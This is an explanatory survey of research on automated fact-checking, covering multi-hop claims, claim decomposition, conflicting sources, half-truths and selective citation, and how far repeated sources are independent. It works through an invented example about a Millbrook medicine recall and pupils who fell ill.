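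The researchers had a language model write sound arguments with the same form as particular fallacies. Human judges accepted 67 of a sample of 72 as valid. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled 38% of these look-alikes as fallacies, compared with 24% of the ordinary sound comments in an existing test. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 67% and 54%. Qwen3.6-27B flagged about 33% of each.

A further comparison supports the explanation better than these rates do. For each fallacy, the researchers also had the model write a sound argument on the same topic but with a different form. The three detectors gave these arguments the original fallacy's label at most 0.5% of the time, and gave it to the look-alikes 25 to 46 percentage points more often. The labels evidently depend on an argument's form, although the effect was weaker in Sonnet 5 than in Haiku 4.5.

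The rates depend heavily on the prompt. When Singh and colleagues asked whether an argument was fallacious without asking for the type of fallacy, all three models flagged the look-alikes less often than the ordinary comments. The models also had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, and allowing it might have reduced the false alarms.

These arguments come from online discussions and do not cite studies, so the rates cannot be applied to citation checking, but the same confusion could easily arise there. Citing a trial in 400 adults to say that a medicine shortens colds in adults and citing three patients to claim a cure both involve generalising from a sample, but only the second is a hasty generalisation. Nobody appears to have repeated the MissciPlus test on true claims with models from 2026. A good repetition would need true claims that go slightly beyond their source, like the one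 about colds, because a detector is most likely to reject those by mistake.

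## Why is one document not enough, and how are several combined?

A claim can report facts from two documents correctly and still be false, because it may connect them wrongly. A checker who compares the claim with each document separately can easily miss this error, since the connection may not appear in either one. Lei and Huang (2023), in *Identifying Conspiracy Theories News based on Event Relation Graph*, observe that people can make up a conspiracy story by mixing unrelated events.

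### Two accurate reports and a false claim

This example is invented. In March 2024 a newspaper reports that inspectors have found mould in bottles of a cold medicine at a factory in Millbrook, and that the company has recalled the batch. Nobody has reported falling ill. The article names the factory's manager, Anna Weber, 61. In March 2025 another newspaper reports that 40 pupils at a Millbrook school have gone home with stomach pains, and that doctors don't yet know why. It quotes the school's nurse, Anna Weber, 29. A week later, laboratory tests show that the pupils had norovirus.

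Before the test results come out, someone links to both articles in a post: "Mouldy cold medicine made 40 Millbrook pupils ill in March. Anna Weber, who ran the factory, is the school's nurse!"

| | Article on the recall | Article on the school | What the post assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Anna Weber, 61, factory manager | Anna Weber, 29, school nurse | They are one person. |
| **Date** | March 2024 | March 2025 | Both events happened in the same month. |
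| **Cause and effect** | Mould, but no reported illness | Illness, but no known cause | The mould caused the illness. |

Each assumption is a false premise like those in Missci, except that it connects two documents. Researchers call each document a "hop", and the post is a *multi-hop claim* because a checker must combine facts from both articles to settle it.

### The steps of the check

*Claim decomposition* means splitting a claim into smaller statements and checking them one by one. The post yields four:

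- A factory in Millbrook produced mouldy cold medicine.
- Anna Weber ran the factory.
- Forty pupils in Millbrook fell ill in March.
- Anna Weber is the school's nurse.

The detector then retrieves evidence for each statement. The article on the recall supports both statements about the factory, and the article on the school supports those about the pupils and the nurse. If the detector applies the rule that a claim is true when all its parts are true, it will label the post true.

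The four statements leave out the links between them, which are what make the post alarming. If s₁ to s₄ stand for the statements and ∧ means "and", the detector has checked s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ s₃ ∧ s₄. But the post asserts s₁ ∧ s₂ ∧ s₃ ∧ s₄ ∧ l₁ ∧ l₂ ∧ l₃, where l₁, l₂ and l₃ are the links in the table. These are that the statements refer to the same Anna Weber, that they refer to the same March, and that mould caused the illness. A detector can avoid this mistake by writing out the links as further statements, such as "The mould made the pupils ill", and checking those too.

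To test the links, the detector has to match people, places, times and quantities across documents. Both articles concern the same town, and this correct match makes the wrong ones more believable. The ages show that the two Anna Webers are different people, and the publication dates show that the events were a year apart. A program that only compares words could miss both differences, because the name and the month are identical. Matching events is also difficult, since two reporters may describe the same event differently. According to *Argument-Centric Causal Intervention Method for Mitigating Bias in Cross-Document Event Coreference Resolution* (2025), methods that match events well within one document do worse across documents for this reason.

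Neither article connects the medicine with the pupils, but the dates don't rule out a connection, because a family could have kept a recalled bottle for a year. Based on these two documents alone, the right label for the causal link is "not enough information".

Finally, the detector combines the results. A sensible rule is to label the claim "supported" only if the evidence supports every statement and every link, and "refuted" if it contradicts any of them. The post is refuted because the nurse never ran the factory, regardless of what made the pupils ill. A claim that passes this check can still mislead by leaving something out, as the next section explains.

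Splitting a claim too little is also risky. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes cases where a system treated a statement with several parts as one unit and accepted it on evidence for only some of the parts.

### Claims that need two to four articles

*HoVer* (Jiang, Bordia and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used collection of 26,171 claims, each of which requires two to four Wikipedia articles to check. Workers began with claims that combine information from two articles, such as the claim that the racing driver Patrick Carpentier drives a Ford Fusion, a model introduced for 2006. They then replaced names with descriptions from other articles, so that Carpentier became "The Rookie of The Year in the 1997 CART season". A system has to find out who that was before it can check what he drives. Workers and software produced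 false claims by negating true ones, making them more specific or more general, or replacing a word or name.

The annotators had trouble telling "refuted" from "not enough information". In a check of 100 claims, a new annotator matched the majority label only 63% of the time. Agreement rose to 90% after the team merged the two labels into "not supported". Their example is the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 film by an American director. The evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan made *The Dark Knight* that year (it actually came out in 2008, but the point holds). This seems to contradict the claim, but Bale could have made another film with an American director in the same year.

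In 2020 it was hard even to find the right articles. A word-matching search that returned 100 articles per claim found all the necessary ones for 80% of claims that needed two articles, but only 16% of claims that needed four. The best complete system both found evidence in every necessary article and gave the right label for 15% of claims. People did both for 81% of a sample of 100 claims.

Much of the later work gives systems the evidence and tests only their reasoning. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReflectFact* and got the best results of the 11 systems they compared. The system in *Retrieve-Refine-Calibrate* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2026) also had to find the evidence in Wikipedia. The table gives accuracy for the 2020 results and macro-F1 for the 2026 results.

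| | Evidence | 2 articles | 3 articles | 4 articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2020) | Supplied | 92.6 | 88.4 | 87.2 |
| BERT, trained on HoVer (2020) | Supplied | 79.8 | 83.5 | 78.6 |
| ReflectFact (2026) | Supplied | 83.3 | 76.9 | 73.7 |
| Sun and colleagues (2026) | Found by the system | 69.3 | 64.0 | 61.0 |

The old BERT model beats ReflectFact on claims that need three or four articles. Their scores use different measures, but these should give similar values here because about half of the test claims are supported. BERT had an advantage because it was trained on 18,171 HoVer claims and could learn how people typically altered claims. Even without any evidence, it labelled 64% of the test claims correctly. ReflectFact instead relies on prompts and runs on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

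Larger models have not done much better in the available tests. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) reports accuracies of 65.0% for OpenAI's o3 and 66.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on complex claims from HoVer and a similar collection. That test also rated how well the models extracted claims and found evidence, so it is probably harder. Both models date from 2025, and none of these figures shows what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

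HoVer mainly tests whether a system can follow a chain of descriptions to the right person or thing. Its false claims are altered versions of true ones, so few probably resemble the Millbrook post, in which each statement is true on its own.

Zhao and colleagues show that matching a description to a name can hide an error. One claim referred to "a 2017 American black comedy crime film". An AI agent identified the film as *War Dogs* and replaced the description with the title, which removed the wrong year from the claim. ReflectFact therefore makes the model review each reasoning step, with a reminder that it is checking facts and must report any inconsistency. Without these reviews, its HoVer scores fall by about 3 to 4 points. ReflectFact also has the model answer each factual question with and without the evidence. If the two answers agree, the model may have answered from memory, so it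 has to answer again and quote the passage it relies on.

A correct verdict can also rest on a faulty step. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) points out that models answering multi-hop questions can reach the right answer through invalid steps. A second model that checked each step against the passages raised accuracy by an average of 8.8 percentage points on three tests.

### Comparing news reports event by event

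News reports about the same event often contradict each other, and a detector can use the contradictions to find false reports. In *Cross-document Misinformation Detection based on Event Graph Reasoning*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022) built a system that turns each article into a graph of people, things and events, with lines showing who or what took part in each event. It then connects the graphs wherever events in different articles appear to be the same. For example, a genuine report on an attack on Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, describes drones armed with explosives, while a fake one attributes the explosion to machine guns. After matching the two explosions, the system can compare the details. A neural network then estimates which events and articles are false.

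The team created its own fake articles because no suitable collection existed. They took three sets of genuine news, with 2,111 groups of related articles for training, and replaced half of the articles in each group with machine-written versions that changed who or what took part in one of the events.

The system's F1 score for detecting fake articles was 87 to 94, up to 7 points higher than the best system that read each article on its own. Connecting the events explains only part of this gain, adding 4.0 and 2.4 points on the two smaller sets but almost nothing on the largest. For finding the false events, F1 was only 42 to 48, and connecting the events made practically no difference. The system may have done better at detecting fake articles because the fakes were machine-written and the genuine articles were not, so it could recognize many fakes by their style.

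An event graph would help with the Millbrook post only if the system treated the two Anna Webers as different people, because merging them would repeat the mistake in the post.

### Labelling the parts and the relations between them

*M3D* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares claims with sets of articles, images, videos and sound recordings. Its system labels each person, thing and event in a claim, and each relation between them, as supported, contradicted or neutral. One claim described the Christmas bombing in Nashville as an attack on a government building. The system correctly marked the building as contradicted, because the mayor had referred to a building belonging to the phone company AT&T.

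For the Millbrook post, a detector using this scheme could label the mould and the illness "supported" but the relation between them "neutral", which would show the reader which part of the claim goes beyond its sources.

Software generated the 414,405 claims from linked news reports and labelled nearly all of them. For the final test, six experts labelled 3,360 parts and relations in 30 claims. Measured against the experts' labels, the system had a macro-F1 of 51 for whole claims and 39 for parts and relations. It did worst on "neutral" parts and relations, with an F1 of 10, and two general-purpose models from 2023 scored 0 on them. These results come from only 30 claims and old models, but they are weakest on the label that the causal link in the Millbrook post requires.

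### Does splitting a claim help?

Researchers disagree about decomposition, which means splitting a claim into shorter statements. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) gives the usual argument that shorter statements are easier to verify and show more precisely where an error lies, but warns that one fixed way of splitting doesn't suit every claim, because some contain many more facts than others. *CREDENCE* (2026) points to systems that became more accurate through splitting, such as ProgramFC (2023), which turns a claim into sub-questions, finds evidence for each and combines the answers with a short program. *CREDENCE* also notes that splitting a claim into too many fragments can do harm.

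In *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy*, Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report ProgramFC's accuracy on HoVer with two models. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Model and method | 2 articles | 3 articles | 4 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, whole claim | 56.3 | 57.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, ProgramFC | 64.8 | 62.9 | 59.5 |
| GPT-3.5, whole claim | 72.6 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
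| GPT-3.5, ProgramFC | 66.8 | 55.4 | 52.6 |

Splitting claims into smaller questions helped Qwen3-8B but hurt GPT-3.5. Smaller questions may help a weak model, while a better one may lose more from mistakes in the splitting. However, Bu and colleagues ran the Qwen tests themselves and reported the GPT-3.5 results under their original settings. Such differences in testing can change scores considerably. In the ReflectFact comparison, a Qwen3 model that judged whole claims scored 76 on two-article claims, about 20 points more than in this table.

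Whether splitting helps also depends on the type of claim. Zhao and colleagues tested two older splitting methods with GPT-4o-mini. On HoVer, both did worse overall than the same model judging whole claims (68 and 71, against 74). On EX-FEVER, a similar collection of claims that need two or three articles, both did better (79 each, against 74). Sun and colleagues, whose system doesn't split claims, found that the best splitting method scored 2.5 points higher than their system on two-article HoVer claims but about 2 points lower on longer ones. They suggest that two-article claims are easier to split.

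Splitting a claim can attach a fact to the wrong person. One HoVer claim concerns an actor from the film *East/West* who also appeared in a comedy with Anatoly Ravikovich. Sun and colleagues identify him as Oleg Menshikov, but a splitting system confused him with an unrelated John Hanson. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes how this confusion can arise when a split statement loses its context. The statement "Miller has been described as an architect" might refer to Donald Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, in a sentence about Trump's immigration policies. A search for the short version could find a John Miller who designs buildings, and the system would label the statement "supported" based on evidence about the wrong man.

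Metropolitansky and Larson also point out that splitting has no natural stopping point. From the statement that California and New York have banned plastic bags, a system could eventually extract "California exists". To test whether a statement has lost too much context, they propose adding the missing context and checking whether the verdict changes.

In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They split 399 Twitter rumours about breaking news into 1,169 statements, and annotators highlighted the sentences in news articles relevant to each one. Splitting significantly improved a model's verdicts only when each statement was paired with the sentences highlighted for it. When all the evidence for the rumour was repeated after every statement, splitting did not help and often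 made the verdicts worse. The researchers saw the same lack of benefit on two other collections.

This makes sense, because a model that gets the same set of articles four times still has to work out which passage belongs to which statement. But people had selected the matching sentences, and in the main experiment the model also received the correct label for each statement. A real system has neither advantage, so it would probably gain less.

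Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunities to go wrong. Bu and colleagues found that accuracy on EX-FEVER rose at first as the number of reasoning steps increased, then fell.

### The right document without the needed fact

Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, tested developers' common assumption that a system will succeed if it finds the right documents. They divided 2,417 questions from the MuSiQue collection into 6,404 steps. For each step, they checked whether the system had retrieved the passage marked as correct, and had a language model judge whether the retrieved text answered that step's question.

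The correct passage was missing in 30.7% of steps. In another 27.3%, the system had the passage but, according to the judge, not the necessary fact. This second kind of failure made up 47% of the failures, and a standard measure of retrieval would have counted these steps as successes. The judge agreed with people on 92% of 200 examples and was usually too strict when it differed, so the true share may be a little lower.

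The size of the problem depends a lot on how one counts it. Mo and colleagues used a stricter definition to compare two search methods, and under that definition the problem affected about 9% of MuSiQue steps. On another collection, HotpotQA, it affected only 3% to 5%. Even so, a fact-checking system shouldn't treat a retrieved document as evidence until it has found the fact there.

A passage can also contain the right words without answering the question. The expected answer appeared in the retrieved text for 59.8% of MuSiQue steps, but the text answered the question in 49.1%. Similarly, a search for "Anna Weber", "nurse" and "factory" would return both Millbrook articles, although neither contains the fact that would connect them. Ranking a larger set of search results more carefully raised the share of correct final answers from 51.8% to 60.9%, but a better search can't supply a fact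 that is missing from the passages it finds.

### When documents disagree

Often the simplest explanation for a conflict between documents is that one is older. Wu and colleagues give the example of Rosanne Boyland, who died during the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. An early report speculated that the crowd had crushed her, but noted that the cause was unconfirmed. Later reports gave the cause as a drug overdose. A detector should prefer the later reports, just as it should prefer the norovirus result to the first article on the Millbrook school.

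The newest document isn't always the best, though, since someone may repeat the old speculation a year later. In their survey, Kekatos and colleagues relate this problem to *belief revision*, the formal study of how a rational agent should change its beliefs when new information contradicts them. Some versions of the theory allow the agent to reject new information that isn't credible enough. The survey found no work that uses these versions to keep published fact-checks up to date.

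Some conflicts disappear when the detector compares the scope of the statements. If one report counts 40 sick pupils at the school and another counts 55 sick people in the whole town, both can be right. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast on electric vehicles in which a guest called John Smith supports government regulations. A system that reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations" may find evidence that he opposes regulations in healthcare and wrongly conclude that the statement is false.

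If two documents really disagree about the same thing at the same time, the detector has to weigh the evidence behind them. A laboratory test of the pupils should count for more than a parent's guess, even if ten parents post the same guess. Counting documents is unreliable because they may all repeat one original, a problem discussed in a later section. The event-graph system and M3D largely avoid the issue because they rely on the assumption that genuine reports agree. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for example when one article reports nine people at a scene and a photograph in another shows seven. They also warn that fake stories about a conspiracy often closely resemble each other.

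When the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the detector can abstain. Metropolitansky and Larson's program, Claimify, extracts nothing from a sentence if the context leaves its meaning unclear. Akhter and colleagues found that abstaining on a part of a claim harmed the final verdict less than a confident but wrong label did. A detector can also abstain on one link and still reject the whole claim. Before the test results came out, the best answer to the Millbrook post would have been that the nurse had never run the factory, and that nobody yet knew what had made the pupils ill.

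## What if every cited fact is true?

The Millbrook post was false because the nurse had never run the factory. Suppose its author, who now knows that the pupils had norovirus, writes this instead: "March 2024: Millbrook factory recalls mouldy cold medicine. March 2025: 40 Millbrook pupils fall ill." Both sentences are accurate, and the linked articles support them. The post no longer asserts a connection between the two events, but many readers will still infer one. A *half-truth* is a claim like this one, which states accurate facts but misleads by omitting others.

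Some definitions also require intent. *Beware of deception* (2023), an early attempt to detect half-truths automatically, covers only statements that omit important details on purpose. One example is the statement that electronic gadgets are mandatory for an online census, which leaves out that the government will provide them. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) defines the closely related notion of *withholding information*, in which the speaker believes that something is false, wants the listener to believe it, and doesn't tell the listener that it is false. A program can observe only the last of these three conditions.

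### What a text states and what readers infer

Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, explain some misleading headlines with the linguistic term *quantity implicature*. Someone who asks who came to the party and hears "Amy and Bonnie" will assume nobody else came, although the answer would still be true if ten other people had been there. The Hill, a Washington news outlet, ran the headline "Top health expert says vaccinated people are spreading delta variant". A reader could easily infer that vaccinated people spread it at least as much as unvaccinated people. The article doesn't suggest this, and it reports that experts were encouraging vaccination to reduce transmission.

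Another example is a *Washington Post* headline, later changed: "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". The headline was true, but it didn't mean the vaccine had stopped working. Imagine a city where 80,000 people are vaccinated and 20,000 are not, and where the vaccine cuts the risk of death from 10 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. Then 24 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated people die. The vaccinated account for 55% of the deaths, even though the vaccine has saved 56 lives.

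A logically sound check can miss this kind of error. The checker proves that the official statistics entail the headline, but the reader infers from the headline that the vaccine doesn't work, and nobody has written that conclusion down. Kekatos and colleagues propose that the evidence should entail the justification a fact-checker publishes. That guarantee would be useful, but it covers only the sentences in the justification. Splitting the claim into parts doesn't help either, because the reader's conclusion isn't one of the parts.

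Soundness even seems to give the checker a reason to stop early, because once it has proved the headline from the statistics, no further document can undo the proof. To catch the error, the checker first has to write out i and treat it as a separate claim.

### One positive study out of 20

Selective citation does the same with research. Suppose 20 teams independently test whether the cold medicine prevents colds, which it doesn't. Each trial has a 5% chance of a false positive, an apparent benefit that is due to luck. The chance that all 20 trials correctly find no benefit is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. With 60 trials, it would be about 95%.

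Someone can then write, "In a clinical trial, people who took the medicine caught fewer colds", and link to the positive trial. The citation verdict is "supported", and so is the truth verdict, because the trial did have that result. Reading the paper more carefully won't help, since the team did nothing wrong.

How much the trial proves depends on how the writer chose it. Suppose a trial would detect a real benefit 80% of the time, and a reader starts out thinking the medicine has a 50% chance of working. If this is the only trial anyone has done, its positive result should raise that to 94%, because the result is 16 times as likely if the medicine works (80%) as if it doesn't (5%). But if the writer looked through 20 trials for a positive one, the reader learns only that at least one was positive. That is almost certain if the medicine works and 64% likely if it doesn't, so the probability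 should rise only to about 61%. The full set of results would show whether the medicine works, since about 16 of the 20 trials should have been positive if it did.

A detector therefore has to find the other 19 trials, or a systematic review that combines them, even though the claim and its source may not mention them. This extends the principle of total evidence from one publication to a whole literature. Searching journals may not be enough, because teams that find no effect sometimes don't publish. If only four of the 20 trials were published, including the positive one, the search would find one success in four, which looks much more promising than one in 20. Registries, where researchers record trials before starting them, can reveal the unpublished ones. The detector also has to leave out trials on other questions, such as those showing that the medicine shortens colds.

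### When is context missing?

No writer can mention everything, so a detector needs some way to separate harmful omissions from harmless ones. A good starting point is Metropolitansky and Larson's test of whether adding the missing context would change the verdict, which they devised for statements extracted from AI-written answers. They expand a statement, C, into a fuller version, C_max, with as much of the original context as possible. They then gather evidence for each version separately and compare the two verdicts. One of their examples is the statement that "the court" helped George W. Bush become president by halting the Florida recount. Only the US Supreme Court fits, so naming it wouldn't change the verdict.

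This test fails when applied directly to a half-truth. A claim that one trial was positive stays true however many negative trials a checker adds. The added trials change the verdict on the conclusion the reader draws from that claim.

| Fact added | Stated: "In a trial, people who took the medicine caught fewer colds." | Inferred: "The medicine prevents colds." |
|---|---|---|
| None | Supported | Appears supported |
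| The tablets were blue. | Supported | Appears supported |
| Another 19 trials found no effect. | Supported | Refuted |

*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) defines half-truths this way and calls omitted evidence *critical* if including it would significantly change how plausible the claim's implied message is. In the paper's example, a politician boasts that unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and says this shows the government's policies are working. The figure is correct, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and the statistics no longer counted many people who had given up looking for work. Both omissions are critical, whereas leaving out the fact that hotels and shops hired a lot of people does no harm. The example isn't a pure half-truth, because the politician states the conclusion outright, but the same omissions would matter if the audience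 were left to draw it.

### Mainstream articles shared alongside false ones

Goel and colleagues looked for signs that people use accurate reporting to promote misleading stories. They studied news links that about 450,000 American Twitter users shared between May 2018 and November 2021. The researchers ranked mainstream articles by their popularity with people who also shared articles from sites that regularly publish false content, adjusting for each article's general popularity. They then compared the top 1% ("co-shared" articles) with articles from the same outlets that fell outside the top 5%.

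Software reduced each text to short narratives about who does what to whom, such as "vaccine kill people". The researchers then counted how many of an article's narratives recurred on the unreliable sites or appeared in claims that fact-checkers had rated false. The co-shared articles contained an average of 0.94 such narratives, and the others contained 0.58. Part of the difference reflects the audiences' political leaning. After the researchers adjusted for that, the odds that an article contained such a narrative were about 1.24 times as high in the co-shared group.

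The difference is modest, and it doesn't show how many of the articles people misused. A narrative can appear on an unreliable site and still be true. For example, "russian hack dnc" was one of the most frequent narratives found in co-shared articles but not in the comparison group, and Russian hackers did break into the Democratic National Committee's computers. The main analysis also ignored what people wrote when they shared an article, but in a check of 100 posts, only three people had clearly shared an article to criticise it or its publisher.

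The case studies are more direct evidence of misuse. In 2020, Twitter users revived a 2012 *New York Times* article, "As More Vote by Mail, Faulty Ballots Could Impact Elections", to suggest that fraud would decide that year's presidential election. Some stressed that even the *Times* agreed. The researchers also examined nine articles from liberal outlets that were co-shared with narratives about vaccinated people spreading disease. They thought three had misleading headlines and two were old stories that people had applied to new vaccines, but the other four had no obvious use for misleading anyone.

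Such articles can reach more people than false ones. On average, about 121 people in the sample shared each co-shared mainstream article, while about 58 shared each article from an unreliable site. Goel and colleagues suggest that people prefer a respectable source when one is available, because sharing a disreputable one can harm their reputation.

### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how much accurate but misleading stories affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. They combined how strongly a headline affects someone who sees it with how many people see it, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

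Researchers showed thousands of survey participants headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. The researchers then used ratings from other participants and language software to predict the effects of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021.

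*Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota, gives an estimated drop in the intention to get vaccinated of 2.28 percentage points per Facebook user from unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine. That is 46 times the estimated drop of 0.05 points from links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation. Flagged links lowered the intention more per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%.

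The most viewed story was a *Chicago Tribune* article. According to its headline, a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was looking into the cause. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. Readers of the full article could learn that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably saw only the headline. The headline also omits how many such deaths to expect by coincidence. If 10 million people with a 0.2% annual risk of death get a harmless injection, about 770 of them will die within two weeks.

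The 46-fold difference is a prediction based on people's stated intentions, not a count of people who refused the vaccine. It probably also overstates the gap between accurate and false stories, because fact-checkers presumably missed some false stories from low-credibility sites, and these were counted as unflagged. Those sites received 5.1% of the views, far more than the flagged links did. Even so, a detector that checked only for false statements would not have flagged the *Tribune* headline.

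### Looking for what isn't there

Occasionally a half-truth can be detected from the text alone. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) quotes a conservative German newspaper's report on a poll about ARD, a public broadcaster. The newspaper wrote that only half of the people surveyed considered ARD politically balanced, while 22% thought it leaned left. These figures leave 28% unaccounted for. Most selective reports contain no such clue, so a detector has to compare them with other documents.

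*On Context-aware Detection of Cherry-picking in News Reporting* (Jaradat, Zhang and Li, 2024) presents a system that pools the sentences from all the reports on an event and identifies the important statements. Any of these missing from an article are its omissions. To train the system, ten annotators from a university lab rated the importance of statements about 82 controversial events, such as the attack on the US Capitol. A small language model given only the statement predicted these ratings with an F1 of 62. Adding 100 words from a neutral report on the event raised that to 87, and a model that could accept longer texts reached 89. A program that used repetition as a sign of importance did worse, since a crucial fact may appear in only one report.

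These scores show that a model can recognise important statements, but not that it can detect bias. When the researchers ran the whole system on 2,453 other events, the number of omissions per article correlated only weakly with two sets of ratings of the outlets' political bias (0.28 and 0.32), and neither correlation was statistically significant. A simple count of omissions may also penalise outlets that write short articles.

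TRACER, the system in *The Missing Parts*, re-examines claims that another fact-checking program has already labelled, especially those labelled "true". It works in several steps:

1. It separates the evidence that the claim mentions from the evidence that it leaves out.
2. It writes down the conclusion that the claim implies.
3. It lists assumptions behind that conclusion, which resemble the false premises in Missci, and asks a language model whether the conclusion would survive if each one were false.
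4. If the conclusion would not survive, it looks for omitted evidence that supports or contradicts the assumption, and reconsiders the label.

Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on 2,000 PolitiFact claims from 2020 to 2025. With TRACER, the macro-F1 of a program that splits claims into parts rose from 59.4 to 65.7, and that of a model that reasons step by step rose from 64.3 to 68.0. The F1 for half-truths rose by up to 16 points. Accuracy reached 82% and 79%, but always answering "false" would have scored 75%, because three-quarters of the claims were false.

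The experiment didn't test the hardest part of the job, which is finding the missing facts. All the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, without the sections that explain the verdict, so journalists had already found those facts. In the example of the 20 trials, the detector would be given the other 19. The labels also don't cleanly separate omissions from errors. *Recon, Answer, Verify* (2025) describes PolitiFact's "Half True" rating as including statements that are only partially accurate, and "Mostly False" as including those that ignore critical facts. Tang and colleagues counted "Half True" statements as half-truths and "Mostly False" statements as false.

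Other systems differ in what they record about an omission. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) compares an article with other coverage and asks a language model why the writer left something out. A typical answer is "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". A model can probably produce a motive like this even for a reporter who ran out of space. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) instead reconstructs the missing fact in words, which is more useful because a reader can look it up. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) deals with news previews that are accurate but omit key information from the full story. This is an easier problem because the missing information is in the full story. Such a system could have caught the *Tribune* headline by comparing it with the article.

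### Every text leaves something out

Detecting omissions requires deciding which facts are relevant, and people with different politics will disagree about that. An opponent of the government will consider the part-time jobs essential to the story about unemployment. A supporter might reply that wages had risen too, and accuse the fact-checker of selective reporting. Jaradat and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators' perspectives may have influenced the ratings. They also dropped statements on which fewer than 75% of annotators agreed, so their scores are weak evidence about the most disputed cases.

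Accurate stories can be valuable even when they mislead some readers. US health officials really were investigating the doctor's death, and the first report of a genuine side effect would look much the same. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers on the tension between reducing harm and letting people express themselves.

These are good reasons for caution, but ignoring omissions isn't neutral either. If a program labels the sentence about the positive trial "supported", many readers will take that as an endorsement of the medicine. Some omissions also matter regardless of point of view. The 19 other trials tested the same thing as the one in the link, and any scientist would want to know about them, whatever their politics.

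Researchers can also measure how a claim affects what readers believe, which a detector would otherwise have to guess. Allen and colleagues tested headlines on readers to find out which ones put people off the vaccine. In the same way, a fact-checker could show a claim to one group and the claim plus the omitted fact to another, then compare what they believe. The omission probably doesn't matter if both groups believe the same thing. If their beliefs differ, the fact-checker still needs evidence about which group is right.

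Using sources from more than one side reduces the risk of adopting one side's framing. In the cherry-picking experiments, a summary of one left-leaning and one right-leaning article worked about as well as a neutral report. A detector can also leave the post up and add the missing fact with a link, so that readers can decide whether the fact matters.

X's Community Notes system combines these two ideas. Users propose notes that add context to a post, and a note appears only if contributors who have previously held different viewpoints broadly agree that it is helpful. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that these notes reduce the sharing of misleading posts. They followed 19,854 accounts and found no overall change in how many misleading posts people wrote in the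 four weeks after a note appeared. Because notes need this broad agreement, they can take a long time to appear, and most never do, including some helpful ones on polarising subjects, where people are most likely to disagree about which facts are missing.

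## When do several sources count as one?

Suppose ten Millbrook parents say that the school canteen served undercooked chicken. Their agreement is strong evidence if each of them saw it, because they are unlikely to have all made the same mistake. But if nine are repeating what the tenth said, all ten reports contain any mistake the tenth made. Agreement is evidence only to the extent that the reports are *independent*, meaning that their authors gathered their information separately. A group of reports that repeat one original is a *copy chain*.

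### How much is another source worth?

Most sources fall somewhere between fully independent and exact copies. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) quotes a 1985 formula for such sources. It applies to k sources that each estimate the same number, with normally distributed errors of the same typical size. The correlation between the errors of any two sources is ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always make the same error.

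If k sources estimate the same quantity, each with error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the average of their estimates has variance σ²[1 + (k−1)ρ]/k. The average of n independent estimates with the same error variance has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k/[1 + (k−1)ρ], the number of independent sources to which the k sources are equivalent.

Ten sources with ρ = 0.5 therefore count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent sources. Adding more hardly helps, since a hundred count as only 1.98 and the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.

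Fact-checkers more often deal with reports that a claim is true or false, and Shao and colleagues work out the exact answer for these too. Suppose each report is right 65% of the time and the claim is initially as likely to be true as false. One report that the claim is true raises its probability from 50% to 65%. The chance that three independent reports all call the claim true is 0.65³ (27.5%) if it is true and 0.35³ (4.3%) if it is false, so three such reports raise the probability to 86%.

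Now suppose that three newspapers all rely on the same press officer, who is right 74.9% of the time, and that each newspaper gets the officer's answer backwards 19.9% of the time. Each newspaper is still right 65% of the time, but their errors now have a pairwise correlation of 0.3. All three will call the claim true 38.7% of the time if it is true and 13.5% of the time if it is false, so their agreement raises the probability that the claim is true to only 74%.

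| Dependence between the reports | Probability after three agreeing reports | Worth in independent reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 86% | 3 |
| 0.3 | 74% | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 1.3 |
| 1 (copies) | 65% | 1 |

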